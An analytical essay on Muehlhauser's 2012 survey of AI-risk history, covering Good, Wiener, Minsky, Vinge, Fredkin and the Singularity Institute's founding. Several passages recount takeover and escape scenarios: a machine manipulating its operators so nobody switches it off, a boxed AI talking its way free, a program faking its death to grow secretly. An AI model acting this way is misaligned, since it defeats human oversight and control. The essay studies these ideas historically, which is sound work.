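# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 survey "AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far"

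## Why Muehlhauser wrote the survey in 2012

"AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far" is a short history of the fear that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity and what people had done about it by early 2012. Luke Muehlhauser published it on 21 March 2012 on LessWrong, a group blog about clear thinking that grew out of self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. The history begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to replace humans, and ends with two small research institutes, one in California and one in Oxford.

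Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute in California, which Yudkowsky had formed in 2000 to work on the dangers and promise of very intelligent machines. "Singularity" is the novelist Vernor Vinge's word for the point at which minds greater than human ones change the world so much that humans can no longer foresee what happens. Muehlhauser arrived in April 2011 and became executive director later that year, after the institute's president, Michael Vassar, left. In the survey he says he came to the subject by reading a famous paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good about machines that design better machines. He had not yet heard of the Singularity, and he thought the paragraph was probably correct.

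Most of the people Muehlhauser was writing for already accepted that AI was dangerous, and the survey makes no real case for that view. He was also an interested party, since the longest part of the history concerns his own employer and its founder.

### The ideas the survey takes for granted

Muehlhauser used "AI risk" to mean the risk that events caused by AI end human civilization, so the term excludes lost jobs and biased hiring software. It is one kind of existential risk, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in a 2002 paper as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A future in which people survive but machines permanently hold all the power could therefore count too.

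Good argued in 1965 that machines could bring about an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. People who accept the rest of the argument disagree about how soon this would happen.

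Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humans. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, first published in 2001, described the design features that he thought would produce such an AI. Holden Karnofsky, who was assessing the Singularity Institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the institute's view more plainly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He put it in terms of a utility function, the ranking of outcomes that a machine acts on. On this view, the things humans value are a tiny subset of what is possible, so unless someone designed a powerful machine's utility function with great care, the machine would almost certainly pursue something else and in effect wipe out humanity in the process.

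### A series about what to do

The survey was the second part of the series "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis". In his introduction, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), Muehlhauser begins by supposing that the reader accepts both the risk of extinction and the chance of an AI-built utopia, and asks what to do about it. He took his guiding question from Wei Dai, a programmer and frequent writer on LessWrong, who asked in which direction people should nudge the future to get the best chance of a good intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser argued that the thinking has to come first because nobody can run several intelligence explosions and keep the one that works.

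Muehlhauser listed about two dozen narrower questions, including how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, which technologies to try to speed up relative to others, and which open problems are safe to discuss in public. He also asked how people worried about AI should deal with governments and corporations, and how anyone can be sure that a team building Friendly AI will be altruistic. About half of the questions came from his 2011 essay *So You Want to Save the World*, and the rest from a workshop after the institute's 2011 conference. In that essay he had written flatly that the creation of machine superintelligence this century would determine the planet's future. One reader replied that he sounded very certain for someone who also called the problems poorly defined and the solutions unknown.

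Six instalments appeared.

| Date | Instalment | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2012 | Introduction | The guiding question and the list of narrower ones |
| 21 March 2012 | Humanity's Efforts So Far | The history of the worry and of the response to it |
| 31 March 2012 | A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments | New ideas about AI risk up to 1993, by date |
| 1 April 2012 | Questions We Want Answered | The strategic questions again, for readers to rank |
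| 7 April 2012 | Strategic Analysis Via Probability Tree | An attempt to put numbers on the possible paths |
| 27 September 2013 | Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI | Whether raising human intelligence would improve the odds |

The history is timestamped 2:49 a.m. UTC, which was still the evening of 20 March in California. In the fourth instalment, *AI risk & opportunity: Questions we want answered*, Muehlhauser (2012) asked readers to pick out the most important questions that looked easy to make progress on.

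Readers had already begun to argue about strategy before the history appeared, in the comments on the introduction, which drew 163 comments to the history's 49. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, went through the questions one by one. He thought it unlikely that anyone would finish Friendly AI in time, and he wanted to steer dangerous projects toward "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. Wei Dai objected that an oracle is much closer to an unfriendly AI than to a friendly one. Armstrong also recalled that his Oxford colleagues' estimates, multiplied together, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10 to 20 percent, lower than the Singularity Institute's people would have put it. So the readers Muehlhauser was trying to inform agreed that there was a danger, but not on much else.

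### What the post contains

Muehlhauser opens the survey by setting strategy aside. The purpose that day, he writes, is merely to bring everyone up to speed.

The first part, "Early history", covers Butler, science fiction, Alan Turing, Good and AI researchers of the 1980s such as Marvin Minsky. "The Modern Era" begins with Vinge and the Extropians list, a transhumanist email list started in 1991 where many later writers on AI risk first met. After a paragraph on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines, mostly of limited ability, behave ethically, it focuses on Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Bostrom, with a biography of each. "AI Risk Goes Mainstream" deals mostly with popular books and essays from 1997 onward, mentions that academic philosophers took up the subject in 2010, and ends with a bestseller from 1979. "The Current Situation" sorts two decades of effort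 into talking, organization, resources, outreach and research.

Muehlhauser acknowledges that the post skips many important events and people, and he asks readers to supply them in the comments with as much detail as possible. When he reaches the biographies of Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, he says he has to cut the review short there. He apologises for giving Yudkowsky more room than the other two, which he explains by saying that he works with Yudkowsky. He gives no reason for choosing these three from what he calls many important figures.

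### Was the history worth writing?

Muehlhauser published a companion timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* (2012), ten days after the survey. The next day Wei Dai, whose question had started the series, commented that it might not have been worth Muehlhauser's time. He wrote that most people on the site had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had which idea did not seem to help anyone decide what to do now. He asked what he was missing.

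Muehlhauser answered within hours. He said research and editing assistants had done most of the work on the last two posts, the survey and the timeline. A history could also show people more accurately how the ideas grew and how many people had contributed to them. This would reduce unwarranted hero worship and help predict things like how often people come to worry about AI independently. Finally, there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not seen elsewhere, though he had not found one.

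Comments on the survey gave mixed evidence about its effect on hero worship. One reader said, half joking, that such a concrete summary had cut their worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 percent. Others had the opposite reaction. One laughed out loud at finding "Eliezer Yudkowsky" as a major heading, with a section that covered his childhood. Another thought the survey read like a high school history textbook, with three living men in place of famous dead ones. These critics were right about the biographies, which work against the purpose that Muehlhauser later gave. The timeline serves that purpose better because it is organized by idea and mentions Yudkowsky only in cross-references to later work.

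Independent discovery matters more for strategy. Persuading future AI developers matters a great deal if nearly everyone who has worried about AI risk got the worry from someone else, but it is less urgent if people often reach the worry unaided, because those developers may well do the same. A list of people who voiced the idea can't settle which is true, because it leaves out who had read whom. Good, for example, had worked with Turing during the war, and Minsky's 1984 warning appeared in an afterword to a story by Vinge. Muehlhauser's own preface to the timeline describes transmission, with the ideas changing gradually as they passed from person to person over many decades.

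A commenter called Dmytry complained that the timeline was cherry-picked because it left out all the smart people who doubted the whole idea. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, where the timeline ends. Dmytry replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. That seems correct, and it is a problem for the prediction Muehlhauser hoped to make. The denominator of his rate should also include people who considered the idea and dropped it, but they would have left no record for his assistants to find.

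Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the site, suggested a more modest use for the timeline. He guessed that it was a by-product of Muehlhauser's reading, but thought it could show a casual visitor that publications on the subject went back many decades. This may be the best defence of both posts. A reader of the survey asked Muehlhauser to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, saying that people often dismiss AI risk as science fiction. A long list of mathematicians and computer scientists is a decent answer to that dismissal for newcomers, but Wei Dai was asking on behalf of people who were already convinced.

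History can serve strategy more directly if it deals with efforts and how they turned out. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the prospects of advanced AI, took this approach in "Examples of early action on risks", which set out to learn from past attempts to avert other dangers how likely present work on AI is to make a difference. The subtitle of Muehlhauser's survey suggests a similar aim, and at least one episode in the survey fits it. In 1970 Good proposed an association to consider the implications of superintelligent machines, and hoped for thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. By Muehlhauser's reckoning, no such association existed until 1991 at the earliest. A strategist could use the fact that two decades passed between a respected scientist's proposal and the first organization. Muehlhauser calls the delay unfortunate but doesn't discuss it further, having ruled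 strategy out of the post.

So Wei Dai had the better of the argument about strategy, at least for the two posts as they stood.

### Later changes and the end of the series

Muehlhauser did correct the survey in response to comments, but he didn't mark the changes. An early commenter quoted the survey as calling Yudkowsky "an exceptionally bright kid" and could not tell whether this was a joke. Someone else replied that "was a bright kid" would make the joke more obvious, and the text now has those words. Another reader objected that the survey ranked work on a LessWrong mailing list among the "most advanced" in decision theory, and the phrase is now "most interesting". The same reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on decision theory presented his own results, not the forum's. Muehlhauser changed that sentence too, but he kept the description of Vinge as a "novelist".

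The rest of the series also shows signs of later editing. The introduction is dated March 2012 but cites papers from 2013. Its guiding question now ends with a positive "intelligence explosion", but an early commenter quoted it with a positive "Singularity" instead. A copy of the survey saved in its first days will therefore differ from later ones, and the current wording is poor evidence of what Muehlhauser wrote on 21 March.

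The series stopped after five posts in five weeks, and the introduction's table of contents ends in an ellipsis where a seventh instalment would go. Muehlhauser explained why later in 2012, when Wei Dai asked on LessWrong why the institute and the site had produced no good strategists. He said he had other priorities, and that continuing would be "a lot of work" without clear write-ups of the standard material to build on. Two of the institute's most knowledgeable strategists were also unavailable, because one was launching a new organization and the other was on unpaid leave. The survey had supplied part of the missing groundwork, but far more was needed than one post could cover. Muehlhauser hoped that a planned wiki on AI risk would provide the rest, perhaps within two years, and accepted that strategy work was "bogged down" for the moment.

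He also had doubts about his method, and in the probability-tree instalment he worried that filling a tree with so many made-up probabilities was not helpful. When the series briefly resumed in September 2013, he described the new post as thoughts he had sketched quickly, without much effort to organize them or make them clear.

By then the institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematics. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker for the institute, very probably Muehlhauser, said it had moved from strategy to technical research at the start of that year because no one else would start making technical progress, and because certain strategic insights would come only from working on Friendly AI itself. Wei Dai disagreed in a long exchange with Muehlhauser in 2013, arguing that the field needed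 strategy written down in public, where outsiders could check it, instead of arguments that two or three insiders had carried in their heads for years. Muehlhauser replied that he had been trying to get those people to write since he arrived, and that paying them more would not make them any faster.

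## Warnings from 1863 to 1990

Muehlhauser tells the early history mostly through quotations, with a sentence or two of his own between them. He quotes reliably, but he cuts several passages at poorly chosen points and leaves out one of the most important warnings.

### From Butler to Turing

In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. He said people kept giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and that this ability would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. Eventually humans would be "the inferior race". Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine of every sort, which Muehlhauser mentions in the companion timeline but not in the survey.

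Science fiction writers took up the idea. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill every human but one. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), humans and invading aliens both die, leaving the solar system to the machines. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine" describes the mechanism of the intelligence explosion, 24 years before the earliest statement by Good that Muehlhauser quotes. In the story, the people of a distant planet build several thinking machines and give one of them the job of making a better one. It advances slowly at first, then faster and faster as it improves itself. The survey also covers Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, introduced in 1942, under which robots must avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves, in that order. Many of Asimov's stories show how such sensible-looking rules can go wrong.

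Muehlhauser says that Turing expected machines might one day match whatever human intelligence can achieve. As evidence, he quotes Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He replaces Turing's reason, which was that educated opinion and the use of words would have changed, with an ellipsis. Without it, readers could miss that Turing was predicting how people would talk.

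In 1951 Turing went further, saying that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser leaves out the end of Turing's sentence, which says that this would happen in the way Butler's novel *Erewhon* mentions. The missing words are relevant because Muehlhauser wanted the history to show how often people come to worry about AI independently, and they show that Turing knew of Butler's earlier warning.

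The survey then moves directly to Good, but Muehlhauser's timeline also includes the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1948 von Neumann argued that a machine below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build copies of itself or more complex machines. A year later he said that above this threshold the process could become "explosive". A comment under the survey adds a 1952 passage by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who explained how this might work. A general-purpose computer, joined to an assembling machine and a device for copying its program, could collect parts from its surroundings and build another machine like itself. Because it could learn, it could also build machines better suited to their environment. Both men discuss reproduction and complexity in these passages, and neither mentions any danger.

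### Good's argument and its missing clause

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), based on a lecture Good gave for IBM in December 1958, is mainly about artificial neurons. Good describes an intelligence explosion on the last page before the references. He predicts that once someone builds a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it can design a better one, and machines will take over all the problems of science and technology. He writes that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing is to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

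Muehlhauser quotes this passage fairly, leaving out only the price. He presents it as an argument that the change could come suddenly, but omits the next paragraph, where Good explains why. Good thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He concluded that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Good had thus given one answer in 1959 to a question Muehlhauser asks in his series: which technologies should people speed up relative to others?

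The better-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, each machine can design a better one, leading to the intelligence explosion. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

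Good's argument is weakest where it moves from one better machine to a whole series of them. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition guarantees only that the machine designs better than people do. If each improvement were much harder to find than the one before, progress could level off. Good also responded to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent by spending twice as much, but he gave no evidence for that figure.

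Muehlhauser's quotation ends at "need ever make", with no ellipsis, and omits the proviso about docility. The omission is odd in a history of AI risk, since the proviso is the only mention of control in the passage. The proviso is itself strange, because it relies on the machine's cooperation to keep the machine under control.

The short quotation also leaves out how hopeful Good was. He opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He admitted that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant.

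Muehlhauser's timeline also credits two ideas from Good's paper to later writers. It credits Julius Lukasiewicz (1974) with the idea that nobody can predict much about the world after superintelligence. But Good had already written that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and the sentence Muehlhauser quotes from Lukasiewicz is nearly Good's opening line with a "may" added. The timeline credits the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) with the idea that humanity may have to rush toward AI, despite the danger, in order to survive. Good had already taken this basic position, though Moravec spelled out the other threats.

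Good paid more attention to the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). The survey takes from this paper only the proposal for an association to discuss them. The best passage, which appears only in the timeline, addresses the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power. Good imagined the machine recommending its own operators, asking for them to be well paid, and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It would then replace them with robots. It would have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Each early step looks like reasonable advice, so there is no obvious moment to switch the machine off. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. According to one LessWrong reader, no article cited the paper for its discussion of superintelligence until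 2012.

In 1982 Good proposed shaping a machine's motivation by giving it many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it work out general theories. Muehlhauser quotes this proposal in the survey. In the timeline he quotes a very different one from the same year, that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. The second proposal would be safe only if the machine were already trustworthy before anyone had settled what it should value.

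### The missing paper by Norbert Wiener

The largest omission is Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum describes how Wiener and his colleagues developed cybernetics, the science of feedback systems, while designing an anti-aircraft cannon during the Second World War. Soon afterwards, Wiener began to write and lecture about the social and ethical effects of cybernetics. His clearest warning about machines came in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed in May 1960. Muehlhauser doesn't mention the lecture in the survey or the timeline.

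Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by disputing the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People who believed this assumed that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and many of them had dismissed Butler for that reason. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that stopped playing from time to time to review its past games and find which weighting of the factors it considered correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

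Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any such machine, but he worried that they would understand it too late, because machines work so much faster. By the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. An off switch is therefore not enough, since the operator also has to find out in time that something is wrong. The danger does not require a machine more intelligent than a human, and Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time.

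Wiener argued that the machine might be following a badly stated purpose, which would make its speed more dangerous. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. His most serious case was war. Programmers would have to train a machine on war games, because fighting enough real push-button wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation.

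Wiener compared such machines to magic in folk tales, which carries out requests literally. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better check beforehand that its purpose is what they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He did not think obedience would solve the problem. Slaveholders, he wrote, wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but nobody can have both completely.

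Later writers treated Wiener's 1960 argument as an early statement of the central problem. According to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, Jonah Sinick pointed out in 2013 that it closely resembles Yudkowsky's thinking. In 2016 Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the risk as deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. They said that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that "we still have not solved it". They gave him slightly too much credit, since his argument rests more on speed than on superior intelligence. Relying on speed may be a strength, because the argument also works for people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion.

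Omitting Wiener is awkward for Muehlhauser because he criticises Yudkowsky in the same survey for citing hardly any earlier work. He lists more than thirty works that Yudkowsky could have cited, none of them by Wiener. A historian of Good could have come across Wiener, because Good's 1959 paper repeats something that Wiener had told him about models of neurons.

Another comment under the survey gives a more modest version of the same point, made by the British mathematician Douglas Hartree in 1949. Hartree described a calculation that fails if a quantity turns negative and the programmer has not provided for it. A human operator would fill the gap almost without noticing, but the machine can only follow its instructions. Programmers therefore have to take a "machine's-eye view", which is hard because they must set aside their own common sense. I. J. Good reviewed a book of Hartree's in 1951,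 and his 1965 paper cites that review in support of the intelligence explosion argument, so he may have had the idea eight years before the date the survey gives.

### Minsky and the other writers of the 1980s

Minsky used the same two tales in his 1984 afterword to Vinge's story. He warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they expose themselves to accidents. Muehlhauser introduces the passage as being about how hard it is to get machines to do what we want, but Minsky's more original point was that people may not know what they want. Minsky wrote that people deceive themselves when they think they have a definite wish and merely can't express it clearly, because "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." He suggested that anyone with three wishes from a genie would use the first to ask what they wanted most.

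This makes Wiener's advice harder to follow. People can't compare the machine's purpose with what they really desire unless their desires are settled. If Minsky was right, even an obedient machine that understood its instructions perfectly could produce something its owner came to regret. He saw the greatest risk in programs designed to keep increasing their own power. People would be tempted to build them partly to avoid the work of clarifying their own desires, and a slight design error could then put the machine's goals ahead of theirs.

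Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, wrote in 1985 that about ten years after the first human-level AI, people could have ten thousand copies, with a combined computing capability close to that of the whole computer science community. He asked readers to imagine a century of inventions, from cars and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and computers, arriving in one year. Jack Schwartz, a critic of AI, wrote in 1987 that if anyone could create artificial intelligence at all, superintelligence might follow quickly and bring "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history". These passages show that serious people expected very fast change, but they are weaker evidence that anyone feared a takeover.

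Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he argued for building them anyway, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a culture that had not grown enough to cope. Muehlhauser summarises this as an existential risk toward which we must run. That summary fits the words he quotes, but Moravec was concerned with the survival of "our culture". The *Timeline of AI safety* notes that Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's "mind children". He might have been satisfied with a culture made up entirely of machines, which would mean human extinction.

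### Who was first?

Muehlhauser says Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) was the first novel about a self-improving AI that poses an existential threat, but ten days later he listed two earlier ones in the companion timeline. In Dennis Feltham Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one improves itself enough to take control of the planet. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads by breaking into computers and finds ways to make itself smarter. It then fakes its death to grow in secret before turning on humans.

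The claim about Vinge is wrong, and it is still in the text. A defender could say that taking control is not the same as extinction, but on Bostrom's definition, permanent rule by a machine could also count as an existential catastrophe. Muehlhauser even quotes a passage from Minsky that mentions *Colossus*.

In *Other Worlds Than Ours*, a non-fiction book published the same year as *Colossus*, Cade argued that something like the plot of *Colossus* could happen. A nation that had paid for a superhuman machine would want to use it for major decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, but not restricting it would in effect hand over the country. The machine wouldn't need to seize power, because any nation that had one would rise to world domination, and the others would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a nation that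 had done so.

Another comment on the survey mentions D. F. Parkhill, who in 1966 imagined connecting the American and Soviet military computer systems into a "global peace-control system" under the United Nations. The American and Soviet computers also link up in *Colossus*, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, and people try too late to regain control. Good's 1970 paper also mentions a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerized international cooperation. Evidently, one writer could see computers as both a danger and a way to prevent war.

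Muehlhauser is more cautious about Christopher Evans's bestseller *The Mighty Micro* (1979), which he says "may have been" the earliest popular discussion of machine superintelligence. But Cade's book came 13 years earlier, and Turing had discussed the subject on BBC radio in May 1951. In that talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing said that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and that this danger was remote but close enough to cause anxiety. Muehlhauser quotes a different 1951 talk, which Turing wrote for the '51 Society in Manchester and which may never have been broadcast. Wiener is a weaker counterexample, because he was writing for scientists and his warning did not depend on superintelligence.

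### How silent were the early AI scientists?

Muehlhauser finds it "rather alarming" that the early AI scientists who expected success between the 1950s and the 1970s showed little interest in safety. Turing, Wiener and Good are partial exceptions, though all three came from mathematics or statistics. Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made the point about an intelligence explosion outside science fiction. Minsky is a clearer exception, but only at the very end of the period. In Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), he said that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe.

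Researchers also had less reason to speak up in the later years. In a study of past forecasts, Open Philanthropy (2016) found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the field's earlier optimism had failed. That does not excuse the optimists of the 1950s and 1960s, but they had little evidence or argument to go on. Burden and colleagues (2023) call most thought about human-level AI before 2000 "extremely speculative", and they quote Turing's admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

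The best evidence about the silence comes from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, whom McCorduck interviewed for the same book. Muehlhauser lists the conversation among the works Yudkowsky should have cited, but leaves it out of his own early history. Fredkin thought a machine a million times smarter than its owner would be very hard to keep as a slave. He expected hardware to become so cheap that a paper boy could afford it, so someone might develop AI alone and in private. Progress that had taken human society tens of thousands of years might then take hours, and a single laboratory could suddenly hold immense power. He also dismissed pulling the plug as a safeguard, since a clever enough machine could make sure nobody wanted to, perhaps by offering a cure for some disease.

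According to Fredkin, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed asking an artificial intelligence what to do. Fredkin objected that this assumes the good guys develop one first. The timeline credits a similar idea to Good in 1982. So at least some of the field's leaders had thought about the problem, even if they published little about it. Fredkin said he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. Some colleagues told him that he was right but that it would be "a great disservice to the world" to mention it. Others told him to wait until it was more obvious that artificial intelligence was coming, but he thought that would be too late.

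## People and institutes from 1991 to 2012

In the 1970s, Fredkin could not get anyone else in AI to share his worry. In Muehlhauser's account of 1991 to 2012, the people who shared it mostly worked outside academic AI and met by email.

### Vinge and the mailing lists

Muehlhauser thinks Vinge probably did more than anyone else to start people discussing AI risk, especially on the Extropians list and on SL4, which Yudkowsky launched in 2000. People who posted there included Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and Julian Assange. They discussed Friendly AI and Oracle AI long before these ideas appeared in academic publications. They also discussed "Nanny AI", a somewhat superhuman machine that would delay the Singularity until people understood it better.

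Muehlhauser gives Vinge this much credit but says almost nothing about what he argued. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He quoted Good's paragraph, including the proviso about docility that Muehlhauser leaves out, and objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could keep it locked up, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years to come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. This is an early argument against the oracles that Armstrong was still recommending in 2012.

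One commenter asked Muehlhauser to give Vinge more credit and quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said Vinge had explored nearly all the obvious related topics, including evil and benign superintelligence and how to survive the Singularity. The commenter was right, because a reader would learn more about what the early list members were arguing about from Vinge's paper than from the survey.

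The survey gives machine ethics one paragraph. Since the early 1990s, philosophers and AI researchers had worked on it under at least five names, from "artificial morality" to "robo-ethics", and had also asked whether machines could matter morally. Two books had recently summarised the results. Muehlhauser says the machine ethicists and the futurists hardly communicated, "excepting perhaps" a paper he had co-written. He then turns to the futurists, since only they were treating AI as an existential risk. That is a reasonable choice for a short history, though the two fields were not so separate. Good's 1982 plan to teach ethics to a machine from examples, which Muehlhauser quotes, would fit in either literature.

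### Hanson and Bostrom

Hanson had the most conventional career of the three men in the portraits. He studied physics, worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, took a doctorate in social science and became an economist at George Mason University. Economists know him best for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He moved to California in 1984 and met Eric Drexler, who showed him a draft of *Engines of Creation*, the book that popularized nanotechnology. His work on machine intelligence is largely about "ems", software copies of human brains.

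Muehlhauser describes two disagreements between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks conflict between humans and machines would be another conflict between generations, not something unique to AI. In his view, faster change always makes such conflicts worse, and humans would dislike the machines that replace them as older generations dislike their successors. He also expects the intelligence explosion to be slower and more gradual, so he rejects the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from modest ability to enormous power before anyone can react.

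The second disagreement affects nearly every question in Muehlhauser's series, but he covers it in one sentence. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated it in blog posts in late 2008. Hanson argued mainly that progress usually comes from many small improvements that spread from one group to another, so no single project should be able to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite itself would use each gain to make the next one, which no company or country has been able to do. If Hanson is right, there would be many machines and time to correct mistakes, and laws might matter more than the exact goals of the first machine. Muehlhauser doesn't mention that this would greatly weaken the case for the small institute he ran, which was devoted to getting those goals right.

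Bostrom studied philosophy, mathematics and AI in Sweden, joined the Extropians list in 1995 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, hoping to make transhumanism more academically respectable. In a 1997 paper he proposed a new kind of philosophy whose aim was prediction. One of his three examples was superintelligence, and he listed questions philosophers could ask about it. Could people program it in advance to be good? Could it outwit them despite strict precautions? Could one superintelligence control another? He became the founding director of FHI in 2005, and by 2012 had spent more than a year on a book about superintelligence.

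After this the survey mostly lists the titles of Bostrom's papers and then quotes a paragraph about his honours. Readers learn that he had given more than 470 interviews, but not why he thought a superintelligence would be dangerous. The survey lists his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI and could have explained an example from it in one sentence. In that example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

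One commenter who disliked the tone suggested replacing the personal names in the headings with a summary of what each man had contributed, partly because outsiders already accused the site of worshipping Yudkowsky. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had never built a practical AI, and thought ten years of software development would have taught him how often careful reasoning fails. Muehlhauser softened the phrases about the bright kid and the decision theory but kept the headings and the biographies.

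About ten days later, Muehlhauser wrote in the preface to his timeline that ideas like these do not come from a "Few Great Men". The survey has some evidence for this. In 1998 Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on Vinge's paper, and 13 people did. Yudkowsky thought one of them, the Extropian Max More, underestimated how different an AI would be from a human, and this prompted him to begin "Coding a Transhuman AI", his first long work on the subject. The work therefore began as a reply to More's comment on Vinge, but Muehlhauser puts the story under the heading "Eliezer Yudkowsky" and presents it as part of one man's career.

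### What the Singularity Institute was for

Yudkowsky discovered transhumanism at 11. He became committed to the Singularity when he read a passage by Vinge that called it "a place where extrapolation breaks down". He thought that Vinge was right and that he would spend the rest of his life on this. The passage doesn't warn of danger. One commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky would have thought of Friendly AI several years earlier if he had first met the idea in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the superintelligence threatens a whole galactic civilization.

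According to the survey, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked to Yudkowsky at a gathering in May 2000 about launching "an organization specializing in AI safety", and he formed the Singularity Institute that July. The institute, now called MIRI, says instead that the three of them founded it to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem.

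The documents from 2000 support the later account. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute about seven months before it existed. He wanted a "seed AI", a program that begins below human level and redesigns itself until it is far above it, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He already worried about extinction, but he expected it to come from a war fought with nanotechnology, and he saw AI as the way to win the race against that war. He wanted supporters to resist or evade regulation of AI, by moving the project to Australia or China if necessary. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of directors that lost its nerve just before the launch and meddled with the design, "demanding unworkable Asimov Laws". An organization specializing in AI safety would presumably have wanted a board that could stop a launch.

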